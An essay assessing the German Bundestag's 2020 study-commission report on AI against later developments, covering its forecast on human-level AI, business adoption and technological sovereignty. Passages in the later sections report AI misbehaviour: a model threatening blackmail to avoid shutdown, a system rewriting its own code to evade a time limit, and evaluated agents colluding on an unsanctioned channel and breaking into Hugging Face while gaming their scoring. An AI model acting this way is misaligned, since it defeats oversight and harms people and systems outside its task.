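# The German Bundestag's 2020 Report on Artificial Intelligence, Compared with What Followed

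## The commission and its report, 2018 to 2020

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. From 2018 to 2020 its members, half of them politicians and half outside experts, examined how artificial intelligence (AI) was changing the economy, the state and everyday life, and what lawmakers should do about it. Their final report of about 800 pages was published on 28 October 2020 as Drucksache (parliamentary paper) 19/23700. It records what a parliament with expert advice expected of AI two years before ChatGPT came out and chatbots brought the technology to hundreds of millions of people.

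The report contains forecasts, goals and recommendations. Later events can prove a forecast wrong, but a goal can be sensible even if the country misses it, and a recommendation can be good even if the government ignores it.

### A body that advises

Germans call such a body an Enquete commission, after the French word for an inquiry. The Bundestag's rules of procedure provide for these commissions to prepare decisions on large and important subjects. According to a Bundestag guide, they mainly gather and evaluate information on the effects of technical, economic and social change and show parliament how it might respond. Unlike in the permanent committees, outside experts work in them on equal terms with members of parliament.

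Despite this equal standing, Enquete commissions are advisory bodies with no right to initiate legislation, according to the Bundestag's archived page *Tasks of study commissions*. Parliament may reconsider their recommendations before accepting them, and may refer them to the specialised committees. A permanent committee submits a "recommendation for a resolution", while an Enquete commission submits only a "recommendation". The recommendations do not bind the government either.

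Four parliamentary groups introduced the motion to set up the commission on AI: the Christian Democrats with their Bavarian sister party (CDU/CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the liberal FDP and The Left. Sources differ on when it was set up. The executive summary of the final report, which the Bundestag (2020) also issued in English, gives 26 June 2018. The plenary minutes of the Bundestag (2018) list the motion under 28 June, and the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), a press release from that day, reported the decision as just taken. The commission first met on 27 September 2018, as the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018) announced. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired it.

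The commission had 19 members from the Bundestag and 19 experts. The experts had ties to the parties, and the Bundestag's list of working group members, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, places them under the parliamentary groups. For example, it lists Florian Butollo and Katharina Zweig under The Left, and Stefan Heumann and Hannah Bast under the Greens.

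Parliament asked the commission to study the societal, economic and ecological effects of AI and to draft recommendations for lawmakers. The members divided the work among six project groups. The groups on business, government and health met from February to September 2019 and published provisional results that December. The groups on work, education and research, on mobility, and on the media met after them. The full commission and the project groups held 94 meetings, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), a trade unionist and a Social Democrat who sat on the commission and later compiled extracts from its report. Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, the commission held many of these meetings by video, cancelled its planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland, and added a chapter on AI and the coronavirus to its report. Kolbe handed the report to the president of the Bundestag,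 Wolfgang Schäuble, on 28 October 2020 (Bundestag picture archive, 2020).

### The report and its 71 dissents

The report opens with a short version and an account of the commission's mandate and methods. The third part makes up most of the document and begins with a general report on topics common to every field: the meaning of the term AI, data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability, research and the pandemic. The reports of the six project groups follow, and their methods differ considerably. The business and health groups analysed strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The business group also agreed on an objective for 2030, and the group on work and education sketched a vision for the same year. The government group split into three subgroups, for public administration, for smart cities and open data, and for security.

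The report includes 71 dissenting opinions (*Sondervoten*), in which members reject a passage or a recommendation. Other members wrote 6 replies to them. Three of the 71 concern chapters of the executive summary, where the commission had put the recommendations it most wanted people to find.

In its chapter on data, the commission recommended keeping the balance between data protection and innovation in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. It wanted codes of conduct and certificates to settle open questions about AI, with a review after five years and binding rules if they had failed. It also wanted lawmakers to consider making it a crime to deliberately re-identify people from anonymised data. Eight members of parliament from the CDU/CSU and six experts dissented from the chapter and from the legal recommendations behind it. The experts included Susanne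 Dehmel, a member of the management of Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. On the day the report was handed over, Bitkom (2020) demanded that Germany abandon "data minimisation", the principle of collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires, and make data available instead. The dissenters probably wanted to move in the same direction, though Bitkom's press release is only indirect evidence of what they argued.

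The Left, through Petra Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert Butollo, objected to the chapter on business and work. The chapter contains much that a party of the left would welcome, including stronger rights for employees to influence how their firms use AI, and a rule that people, not software, decide on personnel matters. Sitte's complaint was more general. According to Hoffmann's *Nicht besonders clever* (2020), in the weekly *Jungle World*, she thought the report lacked proposals for a different, European idea of social and democratic values in AI, and defined Europe's course only by competition with the United States and China. A similar disagreement had surfaced a year earlier, when a minority of the business group wanted public support only for AI that serves the common good, and not for AI as such, according to a footnote in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung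 der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019).

The CDU/CSU dissented again, this time from the recommendations on media markets. It was probably objecting to a digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social networks. The commission had called the tax a useful way to preserve media diversity, because those services give the platforms an outsized share of the advertising market. Alexander Filipović and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, two experts who had signed the statement on data, did not sign this one.

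Some proposals did not become recommendations. The SPD wanted an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection body for software modelled on the organisations that test German cars for roadworthiness. It would have checked, among other things, whether programs discriminate when they rate borrowers or job applicants. According to Hoffmann, the members could not agree on it. They also disagreed about whether the law should sort AI systems into risk classes in advance.

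The report's recommendations were not binding, and any that the CDU/CSU, the senior partner in the governing coalition, had rejected in print were unlikely to be adopted.

### How the commission described AI

The members chose not to define AI because they found the term awkward, emotionally charged and apt to raise exaggerated hopes and fears. Instead, in the passage that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, the members describe AI systems as intelligent systems that humans design, using hardware, software or both, to solve complex problems and tasks in the digital or physical world. The systems do this by taking in data, processing and analysing it, and showing suitable behaviour. This would be circular as a definition, since it leaves "intelligent" unexplained, but it was serviceable for getting 38 people to talk about the same thing.

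The commission concentrated on learning systems, and in most of the report "AI system" means a learning system. People write the rules for an ordinary program, whereas a learning system starts from a configuration people set up and then trains on data how to solve a problem, adapting the way it works as it goes. The members noted that humans often find the resulting behaviour hard to follow. In their account, a court must be able to examine the reasons for an official's discretionary decision, so a system whose reasons nobody can inspect cannot be used for such decisions.

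The commission also limited its scope to weak AI that was already in use or realistic within the next few years, because its members thought human-level AI very unlikely in the short or medium term. Weak AI solves particular problems or tasks without approaching the full range of human abilities. Strong AI would match that full range, and some authors would also require it to be conscious.

Throughout, the report treats AI systems as powerful but, in the words of its executive summary, "ultimately just a tool". In its view, parliament and government have to find political answers to discrimination or unequal schooling, and may then use AI to carry them out. The ethics chapter states more sternly that only a human can bear responsibility, even as machines can do more and more. It also cautions readers not to expect of machine "learning" or "judging" what they would expect of a person.

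The other idea is human-centred AI, the commission's guiding model. Under this model, AI should serve human well-being and dignity, and its use should preserve or even strengthen people's control over how they live and act. The members also saw a commercial argument for it. People would accept AI they could trust, acceptance would bring economic success, and success would establish "AI made in Europe" as an alternative to systems built on other values. Each step is an empirical claim, and the first two are more plausible than the last. Customers may trust a European product and still buy a better or cheaper one from elsewhere.

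### What else was happening in 2019 and 2020

Other German and European bodies were also working on AI policy during the commission's term. On 23 October 2019, the Data Ethics Commission, a separate German expert body, presented 75 recommendations on data and algorithmic systems. The risk classes that divided the Bundestag's commission came from this body. In Brussels, the European Commission's expert group on AI had published ethics guidelines in April 2019. On 19 February 2020, the European Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options before any draft law, on how to promote AI in the single market and deal with its risks. In response, the Bundestag's commission urged Germany to push for the White Paper to be developed into a uniform strategy for the whole EU.

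On 28 May 2020, while the later project groups were still at work, Tom Brown and colleagues at the American company OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about ten times as many as any comparable earlier language model. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles.

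This one exercise produced surprising abilities. A user could type a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, add a new English word, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without being retrained for translation. In the same way it answered trivia questions, corrected grammar and did small sums, getting every two-digit addition in the test right and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues also asked people to tell its short news articles from those by human journalists. The participants were right about 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-3 was also unreliable. It repeated and contradicted itself, lost coherence in longer texts, and did badly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

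GPT-3 was weak AI by the commission's standard and certainly a learning system, but it fitted the commission's description only loosely. The commission had in mind systems that train on data for a given problem. GPT-3 had trained on general text and was given a problem afterwards through the user's instructions, with its parameters unchanged. This looked like a technical detail in 2020 but later became the ordinary way of using AI.

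### First responses

The government had its first chance to respond in spring 2020, before the report was finished. The Greens, whose member Anna Christmann sat on the commission, asked it 30 written questions, 25 of them about the provisional results on business, government and health. They feared that the recommendations would be ignored because, in their view, no government had ever taken up those of an earlier Enquete commission, on the internet and digital society. In April the government answered all 25 questions together in *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2020). It wrote that it does not base its actions on interim reports or assess them in public. It would consider all available reports when it updated its national AI strategy, which it planned to do in the first half of the year.

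In October the industry associations praised the report but warned against using it to justify strict regulation. Achim Berg, the president of Bitkom, called it a mammoth work and a lasting work of reference, but said that demands for a separate AI law went completely in the wrong direction. He argued that laws should be technology-neutral, and that each sector's existing rules and authorities should deal with AI in high-risk fields. The internet industry association eco (2020) cautioned lawmakers against imposing excessively strict rules in advance. It cited an estimate, from a study it had helped produce, that nationwide use of AI could raise German economic output by more than 13 per cent by 2025. Both associations had an obvious interest in light regulation, but Bitkom's position on sectoral rules was close to the commission's own recommendation.

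The report met most of the trade unions' demands, according to Lothar Schröder, who had sat on the national board of the services union ver.di until 2019. He checked it against 21 union demands and judged 15 met, four partly met and two not met. The two unmet demands were state-supported part-time work for training and the protection of whistleblowers. Schröder had helped to write the report, however, and some of the demands, such as that AI must meet ethical, democratic and social standards, are hard to oppose. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) claimed credit for more research on AI and the labour market and for the recommendation to expand employees' rights of participation.

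Nearly all parliamentary groups approved the report, but The Left, which had helped to found the commission, abstained. Hoffmann complained that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures. That is too harsh, since the report proposed, among other things, a limit on the data parties may use to target voters. Hoffmann's article also reflects the mood of the time. Six months after GPT-3 appeared, Hoffmann wrote that machines could assemble weather, sports and stock market reports from ready-made blocks of text, but could not write a clever commentary or a gripping piece of reportage.

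The Bundestag finished deliberating on the report on 5 November 2020. In December, about half a year later than planned, the German Federal Government (2020) published the update of its AI strategy. In a short box about the commission, the government stated that it was including "relevant input" from the commission's work in all fields of action, but it did not list there which recommendations it meant.

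Like the commission, the government wanted more computing capacity, more help for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms, better pay for AI professors, energy-efficient systems and a European network of research centres. But this overlap is poor evidence that the report influenced the strategy, because the government had also consulted seven expert forums of its own, and several of the measures were older than the report. The largest, an increase in planned federal spending on AI from three to five billion euros by 2025, came from a coalition decision in June 2020, four months before Kolbe handed over the report. Under the strategy, ministries had to offset any spending beyond the money already set aside with "direct, complete and permanent counter-financing".

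## The judgement on human-level AI and how it has fared since

The commission's decision to study weak AI goes back to a short passage on page 50 of its report, which Schröder and Röspel reprint. It contains four claims:

1. No AI system of the day came anywhere near human abilities.
2. Scientists disagreed about how near such systems could come at all.
3. The prevailing view was that such a development was very unlikely in the short or medium term.
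4. The commission would therefore concentrate on weak AI that was already in use, or whose use within the next few years seemed realistic.

The claims about existing systems and the scientific disagreement describe the situation in 2020. The claim about the short and medium term is a forecast. The last statement sets out a choice of agenda, and the word "therefore" shows that the report bases this choice on the forecast.

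Both descriptions were fair. In its summary for the Bundestag, the commission noted that computers had long played chess better than humans, so "human abilities" on page 50 must mean the whole range of abilities rather than any single skill. No system in 2020 came close to matching that range. GPT-3 could perform many language tasks, but it did not stay coherent over longer texts.

Scientists did disagree about human-level AI, partly over a question that no new system can settle. The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) explains that a behaviourist would accept a robot that faithfully simulated human thinking, movement and expression as broad or even strong AI. Others would object that a perfect simulation might still lack insight, judgement, hope or fear. On page 50, the commission wrote only about abilities, so its judgement can be checked against later events.

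### Scoring the forecast

The commission gave no date, probability or measure for its forecast, and the German wording ("es gilt als") does not specify whose opinion it was. The members still adopted it by building their agenda on it. "Such a development" refers to systems coming near human abilities, which is easier than equalling them, so the forecast was bolder than it looks.

To score the judgement, one can take the short term as five years from October 2020, the medium term as ten, and "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10 per cent, which is how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines the phrase. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. A forecast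 of 10 per cent scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, so its score depends heavily on what counts as the event.

| Event | After five years (October 2025) | After ten years (October 2030), as it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes near people in written and coded work | Happened for short tasks, not for long ones | Has happened |
| AI equals people throughout written and coded work | Did not happen | Open, but no longer very unlikely |
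| AI comes near people in all work, including physical work | Did not happen | Open |

The forecast still looked reasonable five years after the report. Chatbots wrote, translated and programmed for hundreds of millions of people, but they could not complete long pieces of work. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the company's research and development in February 2026, four months after the five-year mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 23 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

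Both figures then rose fast. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work.

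The results in mathematics are even more striking, because the best human specialists had failed at the same problems for decades. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported the result in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) describes the counterexample as extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. If "near human abilities" means written and coded work, the forecast had failed by late 2026, about six years after the report.

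However, AI has not equalled people in all of that work. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. A proof is good training material because it is either right or wrong, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a research programme is sensible or a piece of advice is good.

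AI is further behind in physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. Specialised systems do better in settings prepared for them. A humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, according to DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers in the company's own analysis, but California barred them from freeways in November after several drove into a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). If the commission meant all human work, it may still prove right in 2030, though 10 per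 cent now looks too low for what could happen in the remaining four years.

### From the forecast to the agenda

Even a good forecast would not have been enough to justify the "therefore". How much attention a possible event deserves depends on both its probability and its consequences. Governments prepare for pandemics even though they do not expect one in any given year, and the commission had just moved its own meetings to video because of a pandemic. Machines with roughly the full range of human abilities would affect nearly every subject in the commission's mandate, from employment to legal responsibility. A 10 per cent chance of such machines within a decade would have been reason enough to study the possibility, but the passage on page 50 gives only the low probability as a reason for setting it aside.

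The commission could have defended its judgement on strong AI better than it did in its report. Its members had about two years, six fields to cover and an instruction to produce recommendations for lawmakers. Software that rated borrowers and job applicants already existed and could treat people unfairly, whereas in 2019 nobody could have said whom a law on strong AI should bind or what it should require. The members also gave some thought to control, since one of the union demands that Schröder marked as met was that AI must be transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times.

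This is a sound case for putting present harms first, and it doesn't rest on a forecast. It leaves room for a modest hedge, such as devoting a few of the 94 meetings to the signs that should make parliament revisit the question. By contrast, the reasoning on page 50 was fragile, because a body that ignores strong AI as unlikely has to reconsider once that changes, and an Enquete commission dissolves after it reports.

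### Between weak and strong

The commission's categories of weak and strong AI have proved more problematic than its forecast. The same general-purpose language model can draft a letter, explain a tax assessment and write a program. Because it has no single task, it does not fit the commission's description of weak AI. It is not strong AI either, because it still fails at things that most adults can do. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request, increasingly runs on such models.

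The term "weak AI" would be of little help in deciding which systems to watch if it covered everything short of "strong AI". That definition is logically consistent, but it puts a spam filter in the same category as a model that disproves a conjecture of Erdős.

The gap mattered because the commission wanted transparency requirements to depend on how critical a system was in its particular use. That works for a program that sorts job applications, but the developer of a language model cannot know all of the model's uses in advance, and a flaw in the model can appear in every one of them. European lawmakers later gave such models their own category in the AI Act.

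Others in Germany saw parts of this early. In August 2020, two months before the report appeared, Jörg Bienert of the KI-Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, and the language technology researcher Hans Uszkoreit warned in the newspaper *Handelsblatt* of a coming monopoly in large language models. Four years later, Bienert read the warning to a Bundestag committee. Before ChatGPT was released, Röser (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, found that some systems did not clearly belong to either weak or strong AI and proposed a third class, "middle AI" ("mittlere KI").

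The German Ethics Council also distinguished three classes of AI in a March 2023 opinion, which the president of the Bundestag had requested in October 2020, the month of the commission's report. Narrow AI simulates human capacities in one domain to carry out specific tasks. Broad AI extends beyond individual domains. Strong AI would go beyond even a perfect simulation of human thought and have mental states, insight and emotions. The council regarded narrow and broad AI as differing in degree, and strong AI as different in kind from both.

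The commission had no class for broad AI. ChatGPT fits this class well, and the council notes that readers often cannot tell that a computer wrote its texts. But the council means something different by strong AI than the commission did. Under the council's definition, a system could do every job that people do and still count only as broad, because no test of ability can show that it has feelings. A government that waited for strong AI in this sense before worrying about human-level machines would wait too long.

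### German institutions since ChatGPT

Parliament responded quickly to ChatGPT and, like the commission, mostly asked what a system already in use was doing. In 2023 the Bundestag's office of technology assessment, which reports to members of parliament on the consequences of new technology, produced a report on ChatGPT and similar systems. Kai Gehring, chair of the research committee, called it the first in the world from a parliamentary body of this kind, and the Green member Laura Kraft recalled that it dealt with the effects on education.

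Both were speaking at a hearing on 15 May 2024 (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung*, 2024). Seven experts spent almost two hours on a CDU/CSU motion to support large German AI models, and nobody raised human-level AI or loss of control. The experts discussed supercomputers, electricity prices, venture capital and the temporary contracts that lead young researchers to leave for the United States. Members also worried about faked recordings of politicians. Petra Sitte of The Left, a former member of the commission, asked about computing capacity and energy use.

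Bienert came closest to describing the commission's difficulty. He said that lawmakers had needed three and a half years for the AI Act and that general-purpose AI had overtaken them in the meantime. He wanted a flexible process for containing harms that are still unknown, and thought neither Germany nor the EU was prepared for them. Wolfgang Nagel of the Technical University of Dresden expected demand for giant computers to decline within five years as researchers refined smaller models. In June, after a debate about money, computing capacity and sovereignty, the committee recommended rejecting the motion. According to the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2024), only the small BSW group brought up the use of AI in war.

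In 2025, members of the right-wing AfD asked the government about the loss of control over AI. They cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to publish a fictional employee's private information to avoid a shutdown, and an experiment in which a Japanese system changed its own code to get around a time limit. Among other things, they asked whether the government was considering a moratorium on AI that could modify itself. In the Bundesregierung's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), the ministry for digital affairs replied that it had no further information about the Claude test. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, an overview of the research, and on other sources. On the moratorium, it pointed to the AI Act and the European Commission's AI Office, which watches for unforeseen risks, and wrote that Germany planned no national rules on AI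 models.

This was a defensible division of labour, since a German moratorium would have had little effect on models that American companies train. The budget figures in the same answer are less reassuring. The government spent about 9.4 million euros on interdisciplinary research into safe and responsible AI in 2023, and about 7.9 million in 2024. Five university AI centres, which also do some research of this kind, together received 50 million euros a year.

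Government-funded experts were sceptical of the term "general AI". The Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a network that the research ministry supports, compared how different groups use it. It found that marketing mostly drove companies' definitions, and it listed fears of losing control among the ideas that the public takes from media and fiction. The warning about marketing is fair, but the Claude test was real, and accounts of models misbehaving are not all exaggerated just because companies have an interest in exaggerating.

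The older pairing of categories also survived. In March 2026 *Unverhältnismäßige KI?*, a written statement from the Weizenbaum Institute to an Enquete commission of the North Rhine-Westphalian parliament, still had separate headings for domain-specific systems and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. That summer's motions in the Bundestag started from present uses. According to the Bundestag's *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026), the Left wanted the federal administration to take the social risks of AI applications more seriously. The Greens' motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026), began with generative systems and agents that change business models.

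The tone changed after OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In early September the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger of the CDU, whose ministry had answered the AfD fourteen months earlier, called for an international authority modelled on nuclear oversight. He was responding to "recent incidents with AI agents", probably including the Hugging Face attack, and said the risks were real, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026).

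Later that month the head of Anthropic called for slower development of powerful models, and other AI executives agreed. Nine researchers commented for the Science Media Center, which supplies journalists with expert opinion. Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, supported regulation and evaluation and called the risks real but hard to measure. One of the nine was Kristian Kersting, who had asked for more computing power in his opening statement at the 2024 hearing. On the same day the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk raised the question of human extinction in *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) and reported that some experts thought the warnings exaggerated.

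Politicians and their advisers have not agreed on an answer. In October the government and the technical inspection association TÜV spread "constructive optimism", according to n-tv's *Bundesregierung warnt, aber der Weltuntergang fällt derzeit aus* (2026). The same day, Balde (2026) objected in *Gezüchtet, nicht gebaut*, an essay in the journal of the CDU-aligned Konrad Adenauer Foundation, that people are developing the next generation of systems without fully understanding today's. On the left, Fersen (2026), in *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht*, argued against the idea that a country could protect itself from an enemy's superintelligence by building its own, because this assumes that the country could control what it built. Fersen also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that present systems cannot yet cause a comprehensive loss of control, although the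 relevant abilities are improving.

### The dispute in late 2026

The international debate has moved further from the position on page 50 than the German debate has. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *"Sock puppets"* (2026). He is worried because developers train models by rewarding high scores, which is not the same as rewarding help to people, and a capable model can learn to game the grading. The Hugging Face attack fits this concern well, because METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

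Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations, which change slowly, than on capability, and that society should use the time to reform its institutions and become more resilient.

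The two positions differ most over whether slow institutions offer any protection. Hospitals and ministries can take years to adopt a new system, which delays much of the good and harm AI could do. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone having to adopt them first. However, they used computers and access that people had given them, and institutions can restrict both.

The second disagreement is about how far skill at well-defined tasks carries over to everything else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Christiano's side can cite this speed, but Kapoor and his co-authors can reply that the estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are on the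 easy side of their chasm. Christiano's three-year period ends in November 2029, eleven months before the ten-year mark of the commission's forecast.

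## Expectations for business, work and media, checked against 2026

Most of the report deals with matters nearer than human-level AI, such as which firms would use AI and how it would affect jobs and newspapers. On pages 132 to 138, the commission's business group described how it wanted the German economy to look in 2030, writing as if looking back from that year. In this account, AI had taken over tasks without replacing people, and schools taught data science. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, had fallen. Every company in Germany's two main share indices had declared that it followed a code of ethics for AI.

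These pages describe goals for 2030, which is still four years away. The headings label the goals "intended", though the past tense makes them read like predictions. The surrounding pages also contain descriptions of 2020 and some forecasts, which can be judged now.

### How many firms use AI

The business group relied on a study by the economics ministry. According to the passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint, only 5 per cent of firms said they used AI, and 75 per cent said it was irrelevant to them. The Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), a summary of the work group's results, gives 6 per cent for 2020, with another 22 per cent testing AI or at an earlier stage. These figures fit a larger survey of manufacturers and mainly business-oriented services, *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Deutschen Wirtschaft*, which puts the number of AI users in those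 industries at about 17,500 firms in 2019. The survey defines AI very generally, as computers solving problems independently.

Three regular surveys show how firms' use of AI developed after the report. Bitkom surveys firms with at least 20 employees. The Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) surveys firms with at least ten and lists specific techniques, such as speech recognition and machine learning. The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, asks about AI in its monthly business survey.

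| Survey | Earlier share of firms using AI | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | 6% (2020) | 36% |
| Destatis | 11% (2021) | 26% |
| ifo | 13% (2023) | 41% |

The levels differ because the surveys cover different firms, and large firms use AI much more than small ones. In the Destatis survey for 2025, 57 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23 per cent of those with fewer than 50. Germany was ahead of the European Union, where 20 per cent of firms used AI, according to Eurostat.

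The meaning of "using AI" has also changed. In 2019 a firm usually needed its own data and a specialist to set up a learning system, but now a chatbot subscription is enough. A company where three people draft letters with ChatGPT counts the same in these surveys as one that runs its production with AI, so the number of firms using AI has grown more than the extent to which they use it.

The commission described the situation in 2020 correctly, but its remedy was only partly right. Its business group thought that AI adoption depended on awareness as well as money, and recommended an information campaign to explain AI and ease people's worries. Awareness did turn out to matter, and in Bitkom's 2025 survey only 17 per cent of firms said AI was not a topic for them. But the share of firms using AI in Bitkom's surveys rose by just three percentage points between 2020 and 2022, to 9 per cent,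 and then quadrupled by 2025. The most likely reason is that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and people could try it for themselves.

The economic gains are harder to find. The German economy was barely larger in 2025 than in 2019, while the estimate eco had cited put the gain at 13 per cent. That estimate assumed AI would be used everywhere. It wasn't, so the weak growth doesn't refute the estimate, but anyone who had used the number for planning would have been badly misled.

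### Research and technological sovereignty

The commission used "technological sovereignty" to mean the ability of Germany and Europe to build and run key technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Its goal for 2030 was for Germany to play an independent part in the world market and not be forced to buy AI applications and infrastructure "solely" from abroad. This was a fairly modest goal, since a few good German suppliers would be enough to meet it.

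The commission held that Europe was on a par with the United States and China in research, depending on the data used. *Nationale KI-Strategien in EU und USA*, Heumann's slides for the commission, for example, described the United States as the world leader in AI publications. The work group counted Germany among the best in basic research but noted that the breakthroughs came mainly from other countries, often from researchers who had trained in Germany.

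Europe's standing in AI still depends on the data used. It is still level in published research but has fallen far behind in turning research into leading models. According to Stanford University's AI Index of 2025, European papers received 20.9 per cent of the citations of AI research in 2023, compared with 22.6 per cent for Chinese papers and 13 per cent for American ones. The index counted 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

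One reason is computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else. In September 2025 Germany opened JUPITER in Jülich, the first European computer to pass a quintillion calculations per second. It has about 24,000 chips from the American company Nvidia and serves scientists in many fields. By then the American company xAI had a computer with 200,000 AI chips.

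#### Data before computers

The commission stressed data more than computing power. Data is the subject of the first chapter of recommendations in the Bundestag's English summary, which describes its role as central, "above all in training". Of the six priority areas for action in the business group's interim results, which the Bundestag published in December 2019, one is about sharing and connecting data and none is about computing power. Heumann's list of American strengths, which consists of data, know-how, uses for AI and investment capital, also omits computing power.

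However, the commission's business group did name computing power and cloud services among the fields where Europe lacked sovereignty, and it wanted public money for "high-performance AI infrastructure". It also considered the three billion euros that Germany then planned to spend by 2025 little compared with the up to 16 billion that the Chinese company Alibaba had earmarked.

The emphasis on data made sense for the systems the commission had in mind. A machine builder that wants to predict when a part will fail needs records of failures, and one medium-sized firm rarely has enough of them. Pooling data solves that problem, but it would not have given Germany a large language model. Such models learn mostly from text on the open web, and the scarce resources are chips, electricity and the money for both. Evidence for this was available in time for the report. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan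 and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models improve predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size together. At the Bundestag hearing of May 2024, the experts mainly asked for computers.

#### Gaia-X and the German developers

Gaia-X was the most prominent attempt to make Europe more independent. The economics ministry had announced it in 2019 as a network of European data and cloud services with common rules. The business group said it could not yet judge the project, while the mobility group praised it as a good example of a European approach. The business group's caution was justified. Gaia-X became an association that writes standards and awards labels, and admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members. The French cloud provider Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021. Gaia-X led to useful projects, above all Catena-X,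 through which car makers and their suppliers exchange data, but it did not win back the cloud market. According to Synergy Research Group, European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and was still about 15 per cent in 2025.

German developers have done best in specialized fields. DeepL, a translation company from Cologne, reached a valuation of two billion dollars in 2024. Black Forest Labs, founded in Freiburg the same year by former researchers from Munich and Heidelberg, makes image models that large American companies have used in their products. Investors valued it at 3.25 billion dollars in December 2025. Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg attempted the harder task of building a general language model to compete with OpenAI's. In late 2023 it announced more than 500 million dollars in funding, though much of this was research money and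 future orders. A year later it shifted to software that helps companies and public authorities use language models, including those of other developers.

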